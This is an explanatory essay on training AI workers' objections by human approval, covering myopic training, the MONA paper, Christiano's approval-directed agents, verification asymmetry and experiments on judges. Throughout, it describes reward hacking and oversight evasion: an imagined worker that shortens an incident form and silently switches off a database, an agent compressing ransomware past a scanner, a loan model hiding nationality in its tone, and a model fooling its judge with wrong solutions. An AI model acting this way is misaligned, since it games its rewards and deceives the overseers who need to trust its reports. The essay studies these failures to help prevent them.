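# Can AI objections trained on human approval be better than the judgment of the human planners who grade them?

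## What does it mean to grade an AI's objections by approval?

Approval grading is a way of training an AI system in which a person scores each action immediately, based on their own opinion of it, without waiting to see its results. It is usually done through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, each action receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The actions can be answers to questions, moves in a game, or objections, in which the system tells the person in charge that an instruction is a mistake and explains why.

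Objections matter most in proposals designed to keep long-range decisions with people. In these proposals, a human *planner* divides a large project into short subgoals, and an AI *worker* carries out one subgoal and returns the result. The planner can hand out a bad subgoal, and the worker may be the only one able to notice, because it is closer to the details. The worker is therefore allowed to object before it starts. An *objection* is a stated reason why the subgoal, or the plan behind it, is flawed, along with any evidence the worker attaches.

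Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records from an old database to a new system. The planner running the move has split it into several dozen subgoals, including "switch off the old database on Friday". The worker that receives this subgoal on Wednesday searches the connection logs and objects that the pharmacy's overnight dosage check still reads from the old database, citing a query in last night's log. The planner thinks about the objection for ten minutes and scores it 0.8 out of 1, and that score is used to train the worker. The planner then decides separately what to do. They may find the objection sound and still keep to Friday, because the old system's licence runs out that night and the pharmacists can do the checks by hand over a weekend.

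An objection is *valid* if it points to a real flaw, even if no one recognizes the flaw. The 0.8 is the planner's opinion on Wednesday, so a valid objection can score low and an invalid one can score high. The *grader* gives the score and can be the planner, another person, or a weaker model standing in for a person.

### Paying for opinions and paying for results

The obvious alternative is *outcome grading*, which rewards an objection based on what happened after the planner heeded or ignored it. The hospital would wait until Monday, count the missed doses and then score the worker. This is attractive because the planner would not need to understand the objection at all.

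Ought (2022), a research organisation that argued for supervising the process of an AI system's work, illustrates the choice with an AI adviser on business decisions. A developer can train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. Or the developer can train it on actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them beforehand. One reason to train on foresight, Ought notes, is that developers have no outcomes to train on for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. Objections are also hard to grade by outcomes, because if the planner heeds the warning and postpones the switch-off, nobody sees what would have happened that Friday, and a quiet weekend doesn't show whether the objection was sound.

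The larger worry is that a worker rewarded for later results has a reason to manipulate them. Suppose the reward depends on the hospital's incident log in the month after the move, and fewer entries mean a higher reward. On Tuesday the worker objects that the new incident form is too long and that nurses will give up on it. The planner agrees and shortens it. On Friday the worker switches off the old database without telling anyone. The pharmacy's checks fail, but the log stays nearly empty because the short form has no box for a missing record. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the reward at the end of the month reinforces both. The worker doesn't have to plan this. Training that tries many sequences of actions and strengthens the ones with good recorded results will tend to find such pairs where they exist.

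*Reward hacking* is when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates it well. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward requires at least two steps. The hospital's incident form is a multi-step case.

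Developers usually correct bad behaviour by changing the reward, which works only while someone can notice the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money through a computer and happens to discover that it can do so by sending ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developers then penalise the agent when the scanner flags its code, but still reward the profits, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it, making the behaviour harder to detect than before.

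### Myopic training and the MONA objective

*Myopic training* removes the link between later results and earlier actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure looks for the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes the reward now plus the expected sum of the rewards to come:

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The second term gives Tuesday's complaint about the form credit for the empty log at the end of the month. Myopic training removes that term, so only an action's immediate score reinforces it.

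Taken alone, this could leave a worker with little reason to care whether the pharmacy works on Saturday. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, brings the future back in through the grader. Its objective is

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions. The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training optimizes the sum one step at a time.

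For an objection, $r^{I}$ might be zero or a small deduction for length, and $r^{A}$ is the planner's score. Giving this score is more demanding than giving a thumbs-up, because by definition the planner has to estimate how much hearing the objection improved the project's position. The remark about the pharmacy would score highly, while a correct remark that the subgoal should name the server as well as the day would score close to zero.

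A myopically trained worker can therefore still give far-sighted warnings. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways that foresight can enter training. It can enter through the reward, when a human judges that an action will prove useful, or through optimization, when the training procedure carries later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA keeps only the first. A worker could learn to warn about an audit two years away, provided that planners recognize why such warnings are useful.

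The paper supports this with a theorem about incentives. An agent has a "control incentive" on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. The proof involves checking a causal diagram for paths that run from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only through the present state, the immediate reward and the approval under MONA. Because approval is still included, MONA doesn't remove the worker's incentive to make the planner *think* well of an objection.

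The experiments compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA under identical supervision. The only difference was whether later rewards were used to train earlier steps. In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the first model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then code to match. It earned a higher reward than MONA but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

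In the second experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided each case from its own summary, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted loan performance perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model reached near-perfect scores without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decisions on that tone. With MONA, it scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

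In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It could score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the released data to report how often a neural-network version hacked the reward, which was 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA.

None of these agents objected to anyone's plan, and the two experiments with language models lasted two steps each. The theorem applies to the hospital more than the experiments do, because it depends on where the rewards come from and hardly at all on the task.

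The protection carries over only if the approval does not depend on what the action actually led to, and this condition is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. Instead of asking a model to rate each summary, they let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the case and used its result as the approval. The hidden use of nationality came back, even though training was still myopic. A planner therefore has to grade Wednesday's objection before seeing what happens on Friday. One who waits until Monday, to be fair to the worker, is grading by outcome. Planners can still learn from past projects, because the rule only keeps an objection's result out of that objection's own grade.

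Within that rule, the result can only be as good as the estimates. The paper proves that the MONA objective yields the best possible policy if the estimates of future value are perfect, and that the agent does at least as well as some expert if the estimates correctly value continuing as that expert would. A planner who is guessing meets neither condition. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates in the grid world, the myopic agent behaved as intended less consistently. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples and saw no reward hacking, but the best such run showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may reflect unfinished training more than the use of a learned overseer.

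MONA's designers acknowledge that a good strategy earns no approval if no overseer can see its merit, and in early 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time. They also offer no guarantee of safety. A path that looks best to humans at every step could still end in a reward hack, and a worker might pursue, over many steps, aims that its training never rewarded.

### Approval-directed agents

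Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea behind MONA in 2014, about a decade before MONA, in an essay preserved as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The idea has also been called "process-based supervision", a name Holden Karnofsky used for an idea he got mainly from Christiano, according to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*.

Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't rate most actions himself, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once, and Arthur can estimate the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, even for a choice Hugh would normally make in seconds.

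Hugh only has to compare the actions in front of him, while an overseer who judged outcomes would need, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future. Christiano expected that people could start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together. He lists hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, but MONA is stricter and forbids it when it means looking at what the action did.

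How Hugh uses the scale strongly affects what Arthur does. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur drives, because driving is the action most likely to be best.

Objections work the same way. Say the worker thinks there is a 5% chance that the pharmacy still depends on the old database, and the planner knows whether it does. If the planner gives 1 point for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, silence scores 0.95 on average and objecting scores 0.05, so training favours silence. If the planner instead deducts 100 points for silence about a real dependency and 1 point for a needless warning, silence loses 5 points on average and objecting loses 0.95, so training favours objecting. Christiano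 recommends ratings that reflect the stakes, or that reward the action that was best given what the agent could know.

He also argued that the scheme's failures would be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur would become lackadaisical. A badly specified goal, by contrast, could produce a system that works against its users and hides it. In the hospital, a tired planner would end up with a worker that stops looking very hard. That is plausible, and much better than a doctored incident log, but the pharmacy's dosage check still fails on Friday night.

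Christiano's Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits what he can do. The hospital's worker is in a similar position because it is trained on the planner's scores, with no record of what happened on any Friday. What can a worker learn about objecting from human approval alone?

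## What is the argument for a ceiling, and what exactly would be capped?

A common answer is that the worker can learn to raise only the objections that its planners were already able to judge. The argument for this ceiling has four premises:

1. Training rewards an objection only when the grader approves it.
2. Graders approve only the objections that they recognize as valid.
3. Graders can recognize only as much as their competence at planning allows.
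4. Training produces only the behaviour that it rewards.

Together these imply that the worker's objections cannot be better than the planners' judgment. A planner who has never moved a hospital database might not see why one overnight query matters, and so give the warning about the pharmacy a low score. If other inexperienced planners do the same on other projects, the worker gradually stops giving such warnings.

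The ceiling applies to what the worker learns to say, so its knowledge could still far exceed its planner's. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of accounts of failed database moves before anyone trains it to object. Low scores would teach the worker not to mention that knowledge, but wouldn't erase it.

### Who expects a ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the boldest version of the claim. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that developers usually train language models on human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underappreciates. Approval grading deliberately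 relies on prejudgement. According to the essay *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver restated his broader view in an April 2026 WIRED interview that dependence on human-generated data fundamentally limits large language models.

Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe does not. In the hospital, a pharmacist's report on Saturday that the dosage check had failed would be grounded, but the planner's score on Wednesday would not.

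That remedy is outcome grading, and it brings back the problem of the shortened incident form. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, gives the similar example of a fitness assistant whose reward depends on the steps a wearable tracker records. The assistant could earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Planners who want the protection of myopic training therefore have to accept whatever ceiling approval imposes, or find a way to raise it without grading outcomes.

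Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism, and one trained on those from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. Moving past each way of thinking required experiments on the world. This is a good argument against training an agent only to copy human answers. It is weaker against training on approval, because a rater can approve an answer they would never have written, just as many people who could not have come up with Newton's laws could follow his derivations.

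Farquhar and colleagues make a narrower claim about MONA, and they regard the limit as partly a benefit. Opaque strategies earn no extra approval and probably have drawbacks, so a MONA agent, even one that can reason about such strategies, will likely learn to influence the future only "in ways that make sense to the overseer". They say the agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and which they understood to be brilliant only after the game.

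Lindner, who co-wrote MONA, told the AXRP podcast host Filan (2025) that he expects overseers to give low scores to the early steps of a reward hack. He said the steps will tend to look weird, and people hesitate to reward something weird even when they can't say what is wrong with it. That hesitation helps against a worker that is quietly shortening the incident form, but it is a problem for objections, because a warning about a flaw nobody had considered is also likely to look weird.

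### What "the planners' judgment" could mean

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what counts as the planners' judgment, and there are at least four possible standards. Suppose the hospital's plan has ten flaws (the flaws and numbers in this table are invented).

| Standard | Flaws that meet it | Example of a flaw added at this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the planner finds unaided | 3 | Friday is a public holiday and the support desk is closed |
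| Flaws the planner accepts when shown | 7 | The pharmacy's dosage check still reads from the old database |
| Flaws the planner accepts after help and time | 9 | The old and new systems round children's weights differently |
| All real flaws | 10 | After the first outage, nurses will keep private paper lists and the official records will go out of date |

The planner can accept the pharmacy flaw after ten minutes with the log. Accepting the rounding flaw takes a pharmacist and a day of test data. No amount of discussion before the move will convince this planner that nurses would use paper lists.

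Suppose the planner spends ten minutes on each objection and approves exactly the seven flaws they accept when shown. A worker trained on those scores can learn to raise all seven, which is four more than the planner would have found alone. The argument for a ceiling therefore fails if "judgment" means unaided planning.

The ceiling holds if "judgment" means what the planner accepts when shown, but then it is nearly true by definition, because the worker is rewarded only for what the planner accepts. If the standard is what the planner would accept with help and time, the worker falls two flaws short, and the planner could close that gap by grading more carefully. If the standard is all real flaws, the ceiling is harmless, because there are only ten to raise.

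The hospital should therefore worry about the three flaws that make up the difference between seven and ten. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two reasons why human evaluators fall short. They may not see everything relevant, which the survey classes as a tractable problem, or the task may be too hard for them to evaluate well, which it classes as fundamental. A worker can supply missing information by attaching a log entry. The lists kept on paper are an example of the second problem, because the planner could have all the available evidence and still misjudge how nurses will behave.

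MONA's rules allow training at the third standard. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that approval may draw on sources such as the agent's own explanation of why its action is valuable, a prediction market, or thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences. A hospital could therefore train its worker on scores that a planner gives after a day with the pharmacist, if it can spare the time.

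### When a worker learns to speak

The table treats acceptance as yes or no, but planners are less predictable. A planner might accept a certain kind of objection from the worker most mornings but reject it when a deadline is close. A small model with probabilities better shows what training would teach.

Let $p$ be the worker's credence that its objection is valid. The *recognition rate* $h$ is the probability that a grader approves an objection of that kind when it is valid. The *false-approval rate* $f$ is the probability that a grader approves an objection of that kind when it is invalid. The overall probability of approval is then

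$$q = ph + (1-p)f$$

Suppose that approval pays 1, rejection costs $k$, and silence pays 0. Silence earns nothing here because a planner who hears no objection usually has nothing to score. Speaking has an expected reward of $q - k(1-q)$, which is above zero when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=1$, the worker does better by speaking whenever the chance of approval is more than one half. The worker doesn't need to calculate this, because if its credences are roughly accurate, training will strengthen its habit of speaking in the kinds of situation where speaking gets a positive reward on average. The same formula works for scores between 0 and 1, like the hospital planner's, if $h$ and $f$ are average scores and the reward falls in proportion.

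Consider three objections that the hospital's worker might raise:

- A checkable conflict, such as the pharmacy's query in the log. The worker is fairly confident, and planners are good at telling real conflicts from false alarms.
- A deep strategic flaw. The plan moves one department at a time, and the worker is almost certain that patients who pass between departments will have two conflicting records for months. Seeing this requires following the whole plan at once, and planners usually don't.
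- A plausible quibble, such as a request for a second backup before a step that changes no data. It is probably pointless, but it sounds careful and costs little to agree with.

The table gives illustrative numbers for each, with $k=1$. The last row repeats the strategic flaw with a planner who recognizes it more often.

| Objection | $p$ | $h$ | $f$ | $q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable conflict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | Spoken |
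| Deep strategic flaw | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.29 | Withheld |
| Plausible quibble | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Spoken |
| Deep strategic flaw, better recognition | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | Spoken |

With the original planner, the worker withholds the objection it is most sure of and raises the one it is least sure of. Even if the worker knew that the strategic flaw was real, its chance of approval would rise only to the recognition rate of 0.3, so it would still withhold the objection. If it knew that the second backup was pointless, the quibble would still have a 0.6 chance of approval, so training would reward the worker for raising an objection it knew to be wrong.

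Changing the penalty for rejection doesn't fix this. The hospital could encourage the worker to mention the strategic flaw by lowering $k$ to just under 0.4, but the worker would then raise the quibble too, because it has a higher chance of approval. If the hospital raised $k$ instead, the worker would stop mentioning the strategic flaw before it dropped the quibble. As long as the planner is more likely to approve the quibble, no single penalty can get the worker to raise the strategic flaw without the quibble.

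The planner has to get better at telling the strategic flaw from the quibble. Raising $h$ from 0.3 to 0.7 is enough to make the worker mention the flaw, although at $k=1$ it still raises the quibble too. If the planner also learned to recognize pointless requests for backups, and $f$ for the quibble fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the quibble's chance of approval would drop to 0.34 and the worker would not raise it.

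The worker can also raise $h$ itself by making its case easier to follow. One comment under Farquhar and colleagues' post suggests telling raters to prefer many steps that each make sense over one leap that they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. Under this rule, the worker would score badly if it just stated that the departmental order is wrong. It would do better to follow one imaginary patient from the emergency department to a ward and point out where the two records diverge. Some flaws are harder to break into steps, and the rule would make the worker even less likely to raise them.

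### Which premises the evidence can test

The first premise, that only approved objections earn a reward, describes how approval grading works. Better graders would approve different objections, but the premise would still be true. It would be false only if the reward came from something else, such as outcomes.

The premise that graders approve only what they recognize as valid is doubtful. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors human raters thought it contained. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, as one would expect if raters reward confidence. The study did not involve plans, but a planner who has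 ten minutes to grade a confident objection is in much the same position as those raters.

Approval can also go wrong because graders have to imagine the future. Filan raised an argument with Lindner that he attributes to the researcher Richard Ngo. In it, an AI system is writing a book, and a person rates the first paragraph by imagining how the rest will go. If the person fails to imagine that the book will turn into propaganda for AI, they will reward the opening of a bad plan, even though the training is myopic. In the hospital, a planner might approve an objection because they wrongly imagine that heeding it will lead to a smooth weekend.

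These failures don't strengthen the case for approval grading. They let the worker earn rewards for invalid objections, which raises $f$ in the formula. Valid objections that planners fail to recognize still go unrewarded, so $h$ doesn't change.

The premise that planning competence limits recognition is more interesting, because planners may be able to recognize far more flaws than they could find alone. A planner who would never have searched the connection logs can still read one line of them. A *witness* is evidence that lets someone check a flaw they couldn't have found. Studies in which AI critics show people errors they had missed test how much witnesses can extend what a grader recognizes. Debate experiments are also relevant, because they test whether an opposing argument helps a weaker judge recognize the right answer.

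Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* test the remaining premise, that training produces only what it rewards. A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and sometimes becomes more accurate than the supervisor. If the same happened with objections, the worker might raise valid ones that its grader would have rejected. The outcome depends largely on whether the grader's errors are random or systematic.

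### A ceiling above unaided planning

Even if all four premises were true, the ceiling would be at what planners can recognize, which is higher than what they can plan by themselves. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they choose how overseers should grade. In the most cautious option they consider, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action only if it would help. They think this is probably too conservative, because the overseer would need to be able to complete the whole plan. They generally prefer that the overseer estimate how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, since evaluating a plan is easier in practice than producing and executing one.

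Farquhar and colleagues make the same point by comparing MONA with imitation. An agent that copies an expert perfectly does exactly as well as the expert. An agent trained on the expert's correct estimates of value can consider every available action, including ones the expert would not have thought of, and take the one with the highest estimate. The researchers call this a one-step improvement on the expert. The hospital's worker could similarly go through every log and draft hundreds of possible objections, while the planner would have to judge only the few it raised.

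In an experiment by Google DeepMind researchers, a model outperformed the judge whose approval trained it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. It read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right when it solved them itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6% when trained on the judge's approval alone, compared with 77.3% when trained with rewards based on the correct answers.

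The larger model trained on the judge's approval clearly exceeded the judge's unaided ability, but it was still weaker than the one trained on the answer key. The judge may have been able to recognize correct solutions that it couldn't produce, or the larger model may have learned something more accurate than the judge's votes. We can't tell which from the peak scores alone. Either explanation would weaken the argument for a ceiling at unaided ability, at least in mathematics, where a judge can check a solution line by line. A plan to move a hospital's records has fewer parts that can be checked that way.

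The gain also didn't last. As training continued, the larger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers. A hospital training a worker on its planners' approval would also see the scores rise, but without correct answers it couldn't tell when to stop training.

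## Why might a planner recognize a flaw they could not have found?

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking one. Wei gives the example of a sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving it takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can easily check a finished grid. Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and shows you only the product, you have practically no chance of recovering the primes, but you can confirm a correct answer in a split second.

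If planning is like this, planners may recognize many flaws they could not have found, and the premise that their planning skill limits what they recognize is false.

Computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require as they grow, makes the difference precise. Suppose the hospital has 40 departments, and each must move its records on either Friday or Monday. The schedule must satisfy 200 clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "the pharmacy moves on Friday, or intensive care moves on Monday, or the laboratory moves on Monday". There are $2^{40}$ possible schedules, about 1.1 trillion. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every puzzle of this kind as the number of departments grows. Checking a proposed schedule takes 200 short steps. Refuting one takes a single step, because the worker need only point to one violated clause.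 The planner sees that the pharmacy moves on Monday and intensive care and the laboratory both move on Friday, so the schedule fails.

Such puzzles belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

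A planner who receives an objection has less to do than someone checking the whole schedule, because the objection identifies the clause to check. Alignment researcher Jan Leike says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people miss many of the bugs in a large program, but that if a language model points out a possible bug, he can judge whether it is one much more easily than he could have found it.

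### Why silence proves little

A witness can show that a plan is flawed, but there is usually no short piece of evidence that a plan is sound. Write $C(w)=1$ if the evidence $w$ demonstrates a real flaw in the plan. Then

$$\text{flawed: } \exists w\; C(w)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } \forall w\; C(w)=0$$

One line in a connection log can be enough to prove that the hospital's plan is flawed, but proving that the plan is sound would require ruling out a flaw in every log, contract and nurse's routine. The scheduling puzzle is easier to check because it comes with a complete list of 200 clauses. The hospital's plan has no such list, and nobody had listed the pharmacy's overnight query before the worker found it.

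The planner therefore learns little when the worker says nothing. Suppose half of all subgoals of some kind contain a serious flaw, and the worker reports 60% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the worker says nothing about a subgoal, the chance that it has a flaw falls from 50% to 29%. If training has taught the worker to withhold objections that this planner seldom approves, and it reports only 20% of the flaws, the chance falls only to 44%. The planner can't tell from the silence which of these workers they have.

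Fixing the reported flaws one at a time doesn't guarantee a sound plan either, because two flaws that are easy to fix separately can be hard to fix together. The hospital could protect the pharmacy by postponing the old system's switch-off, but that system's licence runs out on Friday night.

### An experiment with mathematical critiques

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test of language models around the difference between finding an error and checking one. They expect models to produce answers that people can no longer grade as a whole, and want people to rule only on specific alleged errors. They call a field "witness-admitting" if its wrong answers can be shown to be wrong with evidence that someone can verify from a short excerpt. Mathematics largely qualifies, since a reader can check a counterexample to one step of a 50-page proof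 without following the other steps.

Eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models attempted each question, which gave 2,464 attempts. The researchers dropped a question if its answer didn't survive criticism. For the rest, the model that wrote the question either accepted each attempt or submitted a critique with a witness. The answering model could defend itself for up to five turns, and the uninvolved models then voted on whether the critique was right. If those models disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

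The researchers also used the judgments of a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a proxy for ground truth. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the eight models, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95.3% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that a verifier doesn't need to be able to produce correct answers. If so, a planner who couldn't have designed the database move could still grade objections to it well.

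The 95.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges considered almost all the critiques valid. Of the 618 critiques the question authors submitted, the automated judges upheld 566 and rejected only 10, leaving most of the rest to people. A judge that approved every critique without reading it would have agreed with the panel more than 90% of the time.

The paper's other figures point the same way. They include an F1 score, which takes account of correct approvals and both kinds of mistake but ignores correct rejections. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score was 0.976. A judge that approves everything, when 95.3% of critiques are valid, would get

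$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.953}{1+0.953}=0.976$$

Because the figures are rounded, some of the verdicts could be correct rejections, but at most about 3%. The experiment therefore suggests a high recognition rate but provides almost no information about the false-approval rate. Marro and colleagues assume in their definitions that verifiers never uphold an invalid witness. A hospital can't assume that of its planners, who might approve the pointless request for a second backup.

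GPT-5.4 can also be wrong. If a mistaken critique convinced both it and GPT-3.5 Turbo, their shared error would count as agreement. Judges also had an easy cue, because under their instructions a concession by the answering model confirmed the critique. In one printed example, the answering model admitted confusing two ways of measuring an operator. The other judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 Turbo voted to reject it while explaining that the critique was valid.

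Marro and colleagues present the 95.3% as evidence both that weak models can spot errors and that they can check errors someone else has spotted. It isn't clear which of the two the weak model was doing, and only checking resembles a planner's job.

People ruled on 186 claims, including some from preliminary work, and the labelling took about 90 person-hours. If those hours cover all the claims, each took about half an hour on average, and the labellers could use language models for help. The claims that reached them were probably harder than average, but a planner with ten minutes for each objection should still expect to run out of time on some.

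The study also gives a rough measure of how often wrong answers survive criticism. Of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged 160 (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was at least 14.5% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This count misses pairs in which both answers made the same error.

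### The case that checking is hard

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from looking at problems in NP, a class defined by how easy its solutions are to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives the counterexample of programs that halt, or eventually stop running. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

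One reply to the post compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall is hard to measure, but the buyer can ask for a taller one. A planner could likewise return a confusing objection and ask for a clearer one. This would filter out some bad objections but also lose any valid objection that the worker can't make clearer.

Wentworth answers that checking becomes harder when someone is trying to fool the checker. He adds that people find reviewing a paper easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. A commenter in the discussion grants that telling whether software has a security flaw is extremely hard, but says that verifying a correct claim that it has one is quite easy. This helps the case for objections, because the worker claims that a flaw exists and doesn't have to prove the plan is sound.

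Wentworth doubts that people reliably recognize flaws even when someone points them out. He cites juries, which he considers unreliable even though lawyers point out the problems in each other's cases. But jurors may fail for other reasons, such as ignoring the legal criteria. He also argues that people would rarely notice valid criticisms they couldn't verify, so a lack of known examples proves little. A planner who rejects a valid objection because it makes no sense to them will usually assume it was a bad one.

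The reply is to look at cases where the truth eventually comes out. In the Underhanded C contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and the commenter found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Someone who claims that software is vulnerable can also demonstrate it by attacking the software if an explanation fails to convince. Before objecting, the hospital's worker could similarly run the dosage check on a test copy with the old database disconnected. The planner would then see an error message instead of following an argument about connections.

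In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, to how easy it is to verify solutions. He reasons that if verification is generally easy, delegating work is viable in a deep and general sense.

### When the planner can't follow the argument

Sometimes no demonstration is available, and the planner has to decide how far to trust the worker. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He separates "exoteric" statements, which the novice may be able to check, from "esoteric" ones, which require expertise. The planner can check that last night's log contains a query from the pharmacy. But it takes a pharmacist or a doctor to judge whether the new system's way of rounding children's weights is dangerous, so that question is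 esoteric for anyone else. Goldman expects a large part of most expert arguments to be esoteric, and novices also struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Novices can still look at how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without being better informed. A planner who hears from only one worker has no rival expert to compare it with.

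The planner could ask other AI systems whether they agree, but agreement only helps if they are somewhat independent. Let $H$ be the claim that the objection is valid, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two systems endorse it. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

If the second system repeats the first whether or not the objection is valid, the last factor is 1 and its agreement adds nothing. Goldman makes this argument about a guru's blind followers, and it applies equally to five copies of a worker that all make the same mistake.

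Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check a prediction of a solar eclipse in 2130 today, but anyone in the right place on that day can see whether it was correct. Similarly, the planner may be unable to judge on Wednesday whether the dosage check will fail, but the pharmacy will know by Saturday. A worker whose past warnings came true deserves more trust. However, this record will mostly cover warnings that planners ignored, since heeding a warning usually prevents the failure.

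### Recognizing some good proposals

Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. For instance, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He thinks what matters is whether checking is easier for the tasks people care about, and he claims this is true of academic research.

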